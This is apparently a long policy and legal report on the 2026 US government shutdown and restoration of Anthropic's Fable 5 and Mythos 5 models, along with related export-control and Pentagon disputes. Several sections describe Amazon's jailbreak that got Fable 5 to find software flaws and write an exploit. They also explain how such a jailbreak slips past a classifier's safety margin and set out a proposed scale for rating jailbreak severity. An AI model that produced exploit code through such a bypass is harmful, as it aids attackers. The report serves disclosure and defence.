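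Gold Eagle resembles the "coordinator" that researchers proposed in 2024, except that it receives reports about flaws in ordinary software, not about dangerous abilities in AI models. A tester who discovers that a model can help make a weapon would still need somewhere else to report it.

A less noticed clause, 2(c)(iii), might do more to widen access. It directs CISA to help state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". By contrast, Glasswing's first partners were mostly very large companies.

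### A light touch, or the start of licensing?

The White House presented the order as a narrow security measure. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it wrote in a social media post quoted in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (Matt O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. Bessent defended its voluntary design the next day, FedScoop reported.

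Others thought the order did too little or came too late. Shortly before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to make testing mandatory. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

The opposite fear was that the government had built a licensing system it could later make compulsory. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but thought it dangerous to give the NSA's director so much discretion, which the government could use against companies it was quarrelling with, such as Anthropic.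 Ropes & Gray expected a more gradual change, in which the framework could become the accepted standard of care if most large developers took part, making a company that stayed out look careless.

Just Security doubted that the big developers needed much pressure, because they would help write the rules and choose the partners, which could protect them from smaller competitors. Their warm statements are therefore poor evidence either that the burden was light or that they were coerced.

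The order contains no penalty for a company that declines, but the government was a large customer with other ways to apply pressure. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company would not agree to let it use Claude for every lawful purpose. A developer that feared similar treatment might well hand over its next model without being ordered to.

Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that a voluntary program could become a template for a mandatory one, and that officials could use the choice of partners to favour some companies over others. They supported the draft anyway, because without it the government would seek access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. The dispute over Glasswing's expansion supports their argument, because the White House objected to Anthropic's choice of partners weeks before any order gave it a role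 in choosing them.

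## June 2026: the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The review process that Trump ordered on June 2 did not exist yet when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Agencies had until August to work out which models it would cover. Anthropic had told the government about the upcoming launch several times, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

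The launch was still a sharp reversal for the company, which had written in May that nobody's safeguards were strong enough for such a model. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams, and by June 9 it considered Fable 5 ready.

### From launch to shutdown

Within two days, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors, and had put at least $13 billion into the company.

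Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that the cyber skills of all the leading models worried him, including those of other developers. By Friday morning, at least five other companies had also called senior officials, Axios reported. The warning may have been less spontaneous than it looks, since *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

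An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source remembered less of a discussion, saying the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei at Trump's direction to warn him that a letter was coming, and it arrived at 5:21 p.m.

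In the letter, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report excerpted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited powers over emerging technologies and foreign military intelligence, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, but did not say what the danger was. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export".

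Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A login or billing address can suggest where someone lives, but not their nationality. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone by about 10 p.m. and left its other models running.

That evening Amodei called Lutnick back, having realised that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). If the official's account is right, better identity checks would probably not have kept Fable 5 online, because the government wanted a recall and used a licence requirement for foreigners as the tool it had.

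### Why vetted partners lost access too

Only organisations Anthropic had picked could use Mythos 5, and the government had approved many of them. Herrera and Nolan report that officials had agreed to a list of 111 organisations several weeks before the order. Those organisations lost access along with all other users.

The main reason is that the order restricted access by citizenship, whereas Anthropic had vetted organisations. A large American bank or software company employs many foreign nationals, and each one who used Mythos 5 could have put Anthropic in breach of the order. Other partners were based abroad. American partners could in principle have certified which of their employees were allowed to use the model, but not in one evening. Lutnick's second letter, two weeks later, solved this problem by exempting the foreign employees of approved organisations and of Anthropic.

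The government's earlier approval of the partners did not protect them when the government changed its mind, because the approval was informal. Officials had accepted a list of partners but had not issued licences, which nobody then thought necessary.

Outside tests had no legal weight either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that the US government had helped test the safeguards before launch, but no statute protected a developer for passing such tests. The tests also covered a different question from the one raised on June 11. Testers had looked for a universal jailbreak and had not completed one, and Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find narrower ones. Amazon's finding was therefore consistent with everything the testers had reported.

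Having Amazon as a partner may have made the shutdown more likely. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, stressed that the warning came from a highly credible organisation that both Anthropic and the government trusted. An anonymous researcher with the same finding probably would not have reached the Treasury Secretary in a day. A developer that wants skilled partners has to accept that they may report problems to the government, and their reports would be less valuable if the developer could block them.

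### Did the jailbreak matter?

Anthropic's main defence is that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found them. Every model it tried, at least eight in all, could also write the single exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in Anthropic's range.

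Outside experts largely agreed. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the behaviour was exactly the help defenders need from AI. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos complained that the order set a precedent against using American models for defensive research.

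The government gave several reasons, in public and through unnamed officials, and they do not all support the same order.

One official told Axios that other models were not comparable threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. This is the best answer to Anthropic's comparison. Fable 5's safeguards blocked access to one of the strongest hacking tools in existence, so their failure would be more dangerous than the failure of a weak model's safeguards. On this view, the easy flaws in Amazon's report matter less than whether the same method could reach harder ones. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post includes no results for the technique on harder targets. But the official's reason was just as good on June 8, when officials already knew what the model could do and Anthropic had said openly that it could not prevent every jailbreak.

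Others blamed Anthropic's attitude. Sacks said the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it. Anthropic could not have trained and tested a new classifier in ninety minutes, so by Friday afternoon it could have met this request only by pausing access. Voluntarily pausing Fable 5 for a few days might have done the company less harm than the order did. But Anthropic would then have accepted that one disputed finding justifies withdrawing a model, a standard it said would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it to everyone.

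The government also suspected that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, Semafor reported, though its evidence was unclear. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this with it. The Washington Post reported that after officials approved the 111 organisations, Anthropic told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked it to. Other news reports named the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

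According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. That may explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. A way past Fable 5's safeguards is a poor reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and whose users Anthropic had selected. Distrust of the foreign partners among those users is a much better reason, and it fits an order about nationality. Amazon's report may therefore have determined the timing of a step that some officials already wanted.

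In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explained the order on the record. He told a House committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. He said that such assessments were CAISI's job and that other agencies had not reviewed the order, which the law did not require. Kessler did not describe the evaluation. If it was a response to Amazon's report, officials had about a day to carry it out.

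Some observers thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied it, and Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the motive was punishment or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quoted the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

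### Two and a half weeks of talks

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Tom Brown, a co-founder, spoke to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, that weekend, and later reviewed the models' behavior under stress line by line with government specialists. By Tuesday the talks had stalled.

According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. The Commerce Department made this demand in the same month that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at its own standards agency, NIST, published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes. The government eventually accepted an achievable standard. Anthropic changed its safeguards, CAISI and the NSA told it the first changes were not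 good enough, and it changed them again. The heads of the various agencies then approved the result one by one, according to the US official who spoke to Axios.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, or to their foreign employees and its own. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 institutions were approved, including government agencies. According to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026), about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier in June. Partners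 in allied countries still had to wait for access. Also on June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quoted him announcing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any authority to require approval of new models.

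| Dates | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The public | Glasswing partners chosen by Anthropic |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | More than 100 US organisations approved by the government |
| From July 1 | The public | The approved US organisations, with others to follow |

After the controls ended, Anthropic continued to "coordinate with the government" about which domestic and foreign partners could regain access to Mythos 5, although it could legally have readmitted them all.

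### The new classifier

Anthropic's technical fix was a new safety classifier, trained to recognise and block the behaviour in Amazon's report. To see why the old one let it through, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 (plainly harmless) to 100 (plainly harmful), and real danger starts at 60. Blocking only requests that score 60 or more would miss dangerous ones the classifier scored slightly too low, so the developer blocks everything from 30 upwards. Requests between 30 and 60 are the safety margin, and most are innocent.

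Suppose a jailbreak makes any request look 20 points safer. A request that should score 40 scores 20 and gets an answer. One that should score 70 scores 50, and the classifier still blocks it, but only because of the margin. The jailbreak therefore unlocks some material that the developer blocked only as a precaution, but none of the material it was really worried about. Anthropic classifies the Amazon finding as this kind of jailbreak.

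Anthropic later published how it wants the classifiers to handle each kind of request. They should block clearly criminal or destructive work, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use" work, which includes penetration testing and writing exploits. They block a large share of "low-risk dual use" work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. They should allow ordinary debugging and repairs. Most of Amazon's finding fits the low-risk group, which overlaps heavily with the safety margin. The one exploit is harder to place there, because Anthropic puts exploit development in the high-risk group and says that it blocks models from generating exploits automatically. That weakens the claim that the finding stayed inside the margin, though much weaker models could write the same exploit.

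Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Some information still gets through occasionally, but the company says it is too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies only to this technique, and how often the safeguards would stop a different one is unknown.

The downside is more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, but even a small increase affects many people because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose programmers send a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests, that is about 10,000 a day. Raising that rate to 2% would block about 10,000 more and catch, at most, the few harmful requests that were still getting through. Users whose requests are blocked get a weaker answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal. Resilient Cyber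 reports that this happened to its writer during a search for jailbreak research with Fable 5.

CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones, and Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why its parent department treated them as an emergency. But the US official told Axios that CAISI was one of the two bodies that sent Anthropic back to make further fixes. The two accounts could both be true, because safeguards can be stronger than any other company's and still not strong enough for this model. The public has only Anthropic's summary and the anonymous official's recollection, and the White House had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

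### Scoring a jailbreak

On June 30 Anthropic also proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published a fuller draft shortly afterwards. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets points on four criteria:

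- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The points add up to a provisional level. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Otherwise, assessors can raise the provisional level if they think the formula understates the risk, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and getting the model to repeat a harmless example from common tutorials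 is CJS-0.

Another of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

The Amazon finding is a good test of whether the scale would have prevented the June dispute. On Anthropic's evidence, the finding scores zero for capability gain, so the other criteria would not need scoring. But a government could score every criterion differently.

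| Criterion | How Anthropic could score it | How a government could score it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | Above zero: the technique might reach flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find |
| Breadth | Low: it unlocked one kind of borderline work | Higher: it worked on several flaws and once produced an exploit |
| Ease of weaponization | Low: an attacker would still have to build a real attack from the output | High: by Anthropic's own account the technique was relatively simple |
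| Discoverability | Low: a trusted partner reported it privately | High: Amazon found it within two days, and others may have done so too |

Most of the disagreement is about the first line. Anthropic scores what the jailbreak produced, while a cautious official would score what it might produce next. The draft favours Anthropic's approach, since it compares the output with existing tools. But a government that accepted Anthropic's figures could still argue for a higher level by saying that the formula understates the danger, and the draft does not settle who has the final say. On June 12, the draft would have given the two sides clearer terms for their argument, but probably not an agreed answer. They could at least have tested the technique together on harder flaws, which would have been the most informative experiment.

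Resilient Cyber compared the scale with CVSS, the standard score for software flaws, and thought it a reasonable start. But it doubted that outsiders would trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates, and suggested moving the work to an independent industry body. It also noted that the four criteria leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak does much more damage in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. Companies and testers already disagree over scores. Gleave, who leads the safety non-profit FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are and decide alone when to fix them.

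### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments to the US government.

1. **Early access.** For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the government can test both the model and its safeguards before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the testers.
2. **Fast reporting.** Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards for testing. It will also send its threat reports before publishing them and join the clearinghouse for software flaws.
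3. **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide computing power and expertise in attacking models.
4. **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

It also set up a program for researchers to report Fable 5 jailbreaks and a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. If it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that criminals are using to cripple a power grid, it will start deploying countermeasures immediately.

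The second commitment deals most directly with what went wrong in June, when the government learned of a jailbreak from Amazon rather than Anthropic and then found Anthropic dismissive. Early access changes less, because the government had already tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic did not specify how long the government could keep a model or how much computing power it would provide, and it did not promise to hold back a model the government disliked.

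The government published no commitments in return, whether to explain its evidence next time, to allow more than 90 minutes, or to leave approved partners connected during a dispute about the public version. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

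## The legal powers behind the June order, and how far they reach

Before June 2026 the Commerce Department had never used export law to control access to an AI model. Its export control office, BIS, normally applies the law to goods, software and technical knowledge that cross a border or reach a foreigner. Users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 received only the models' answers, not the models themselves. Lawyers therefore disagreed about whether the June order was lawful, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

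The order was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. The company must comply immediately, and BIS does not have to publish the letter or ask for comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has often used such letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Anthropic's letter was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

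To defend the letter in court, the government would have to show that:

1. the models are "technology" that export law can control;
2. answering a prompt "releases" that technology to the user;
3. a release to a foreign national inside the United States is therefore an export; and
4. one of the two provisions that Lutnick cited allows a licence requirement for every foreigner.

### Is a model "technology"?

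The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines technology as information that is necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The plans for a jet engine qualify because a manufacturer needs them to build the engine. To qualify, an AI model would also have to be necessary for another item, and Mayer Brown noted that the letter did not identify one. BIS's regulations mention "models" in their definition of technology, but the word has been there since at least 1996, so its drafters did not have AI models like Claude in mind.

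The weights are the best candidate. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called them "the actual technology item itself". The AI Diffusion Rule would have put some closed models' weights on BIS's control list, but Commerce abandoned the rule in May 2025, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". Some lawyers describe the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes it as subject to a policy of non-enforcement. The rule covered copies of the weights, not conversations with the model. Commerce claimed control of those conversations thirteen months after abandoning the rule.

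The government still has a case without a listing, because one of the provisions Lutnick cited applies to any item that BIS's regulations cover. Those regulations cover most American technology, whether or not it is on the list.

Rozenshtein also suggested that the model's answers could count as technology. Export law already controls some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and a working exploit might be information needed to develop such tools. This theory fits the government's worry better than any other. But the letter named the two models, not their answers, and most answers have nothing to do with hacking. A ban on all answers would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which the company and the government disputed.

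### Does an answer "release" the model?

The government's case is weakest on whether access to Fable is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release its technology, and that neither does merely having potential access to it.

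In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also taken the position that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions since, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026. Mayer Brown warned that if BIS now takes the opposite view, many other American cloud services with foreign customers could need licences, particularly security tools that look for software flaws.

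The House seems to have shared the older view. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending in June. It would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power, but some members may only have wanted to remove doubt, and courts usually read little into bills that have not become law.

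The government's best reply is that a frontier model differs from ordinary cloud software. Unlike a payroll program, Mythos 5 can return a working exploit that its user did not know how to write. A foreign laboratory can also copy some of a model's abilities by sending it a vast number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. This works even though the weights never leave the developer's servers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign developers did this, so the government could quote the company's warnings in court.

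The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse-engineering software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A patient engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but BIS's rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. If giving someone object code does not count as releasing the source code, it is hard to see why giving them a model's answers should count as releasing the model just because the answers can be used for distillation.

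Distillation also takes far more questions than an ordinary customer asks. The risk of it justifies limiting heavy use or investigating accounts that appear to be collecting data for a rival, but it hardly justifies stopping a French accountant from asking about a spreadsheet. Besides, a laboratory could distil Claude Opus 4.8, which the order left on sale.

### Foreigners inside the United States

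If an answer does release the model, giving that answer to a foreign person in the United States is almost automatically an export. BIS's deemed-export rule treats the release of technology to such a person as an export to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco receives controlled plans, for example, the law treats the plans as exported to Canada. The rule does not apply to American citizens or lawful permanent residents.

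The government's argument is strongest for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Those who work directly with the weights have access to the technology itself, so the government doesn't need a theory about prompts. But Rozenshtein warned that excluding these employees could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Lutnick's second letter exempted them for Mythos 5. He gave up this part of the order first, although it was one of the legally safest, because it was also one of the most self-defeating.

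A customer's obligations could extend beyond the people who log in to Claude. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for indirect use as well. A sales tool or an automated agent might send requests to Fable 5 in the background, so a foreign employee who used it would have had access without knowing. An American bank might have to trace every such connection before certifying that only Americans used the model.

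### The exception for published software

BIS's regulations do not cover software that its maker has published. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exclusion because Fable 5 was available to the public.

The government would have trouble arguing that Fable 5 was unpublished because the public could use it but not download it, copy it or pass it on. If answering a prompt releases the model, Anthropic had been releasing Fable 5 to anyone with an account since June 9, which looks a lot like publishing it. If the public received only answers, then so did foreigners, and there was no export. The government could instead argue that Anthropic's terms of use restricted what customers did with the model, so access was public but not unconditional.

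The exception would help much less with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. It would help most with an open-weight model, so export law is weakest against releases that nobody can reverse.

### A rule about military intelligence

Lutnick cited 15 CFR 744.22, which concerns military intelligence services in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Under it, BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will end up with such a service. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk. But that finding would not easily justify requiring a licence for every foreigner, including people with no apparent link to those services.

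A ban based on nationality does little to stop people who lie about their nationality. The government could argue that only a ban on all foreigners would keep the listed services out, because a Chinese intelligence officer could sign up with a false name, a Norwegian address and a stolen credit card, and Anthropic could not reliably check anybody's nationality. But the same officer could just as easily pose as an American, and the letter left Americans free to use both models. The ban works better against organisations that Anthropic had vetted and knew to be foreign, such as the Mythos partners that officials reportedly distrusted.

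### Interim controls

The other provision that Lutnick cited, 50 USC 4817, is a better fit. Congress wrote it for emerging technologies that are essential to national security but not yet on the control lists. It allows Commerce to impose interim controls, including by telling a company that it needs a licence, and it is not limited to military intelligence or to a list of countries.

The strongest defence of the June order would start with the government's account, in which Amazon had found a way into an unusually strong hacking tool that foreign spies and rival laboratories could reach through ordinary accounts. The Commerce Department imposed a temporary control and lifted it 18 days later, after its experts had tested the safeguards. A judge with no technical background might well hesitate to call the order unreasonable.

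But under section 4817, agencies are supposed to identify an emerging technology together, in a process that includes public notice and comment, before Commerce controls it. The government could reply that interim controls exist because this process is slow, but that is less convincing if nobody had started the process for frontier models. The section also covers only exports, re-exports and transfers, so relying on it still leaves open whether a model's answer is an export.

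Rozenshtein had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but he still thought the export order had "at least a facially plausible legal framework", though he wrote before the letter became public. The Harvard Law Review essay, written after Bloomberg printed the letter, called the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". Commerce could have given the order a stronger basis by publishing technical criteria for worrying models and putting any model that met them into a temporary category of the control list, as Mayer Brown suggested for future cases. Other developers would then have known which models were covered.

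The government could also use sanctions law. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already forbid companies to provide some cloud services, so the Treasury does not need to prove that a service "releases" anything. But the president would have to rely on a declared national emergency, and the emergency powers act protects the exchange of "informational materials", which arguably include a language model's answers.

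### Speech, and the need for a clear law

Anthropic or a customer could also object that the order restricts speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, challenged a rule that required a licence to export it. A district court agreed with him that software can be speech, but the dispute never reached the Supreme Court, and the law remains unsettled. Anthropic's claim is weaker than Bernstein's because it was selling a service, while he wanted to publish and teach his own work.

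Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms and the text people use it to write, but probably not its weights. They think a licensing scheme for powerful models could still survive if it had proper procedures. They worry more about the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. They conclude that officials would need a new statute, which is a significant concession because both want the government to be able to restrict dangerous models. Commerce would answer that the 2018 act already gives clear permission, at least for technology that endangers national security, but the act never mentions answering prompts.

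### Why a company obeys anyway

Anthropic thought the order was wrong but switched the models off within about five hours. A company in its position has little choice but to comply, even with a good legal argument.

A wilful violation of the 2018 act can bring a criminal fine of $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. A company that had received a letter from the Commerce Secretary would find it hard to claim that its violation was accidental. The civil fine is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If each foreign user counted as one violation, a thousand users could lead to $300 million in fines. Commerce can also bar a company from exporting anything controlled. Obeying is much safer, because American contract law generally excuses a supplier that follows a government order in good faith, even if a court later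 finds the order invalid.

A company could not easily have challenged the order in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges can normally strike down agency decisions that are arbitrary, badly explained or contrary to a statute. But 50 USC 4821 exempts export control decisions from that act's rules on procedure and court review. An agency would ordinarily have to explain a reversal like BIS's change of position on cloud access, but the exemption removes the usual way of making it do so. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that officials went plainly beyond their powers, though the second argument rarely succeeds.

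Lawsuits are also slower than negotiations. Anthropic received the Pentagon's blacklisting letter on March 4 and won a preliminary injunction 22 days later, on March 26, which is very fast for a court. At the same pace, a suit over the June letter would have produced an injunction on July 4, three days after Fable 5 had returned.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes litigation technology and has employees in Canada, sued instead, in federal court in Washington on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform. It argued that the order went beyond what the 2018 act allows, and that the model and its answers were protected informational materials. It asked the judge to cancel the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion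 also signalled it would seek an injunction.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Legion got its model back, which left the court little reason to decide the case. A judge can continue to hear such a case if the government might easily do the same thing again, and the BIS chief's remark in July about the "tools at our disposal" would have helped Legion argue that it might. But no court appears to have ruled on the order's legality, so a developer that receives a similar letter has no precedent to rely on.

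### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon had used a different kind of power against Anthropic. Commerce can forbid a developer to supply its customers, while the Pentagon, as a customer, can refuse to buy the product and stop its contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms banned them from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, and on February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that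 it was essential to it. Anthropic refused to lift the restrictions.

Reports date the designation to either February or March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains why. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received the letter on March 4.

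Hegseth relied on two laws, and challenges under one of them can only go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on March 9 and got opposite results.

| | District court, Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 USC 3252 | 41 USC 4713 |
| The risk it covers | That "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a system |
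| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the government's actions | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also ruled that it had denied the company a hearing and misused the statute. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo, written one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. In it, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. But the company could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government later stopped relying on that claim, arguing instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin also noted that the day after the designation, the memo's author had emailed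 Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon more deference. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, even without bad intentions. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at saboteurs who work by deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, called the ruling a troubling precedent.

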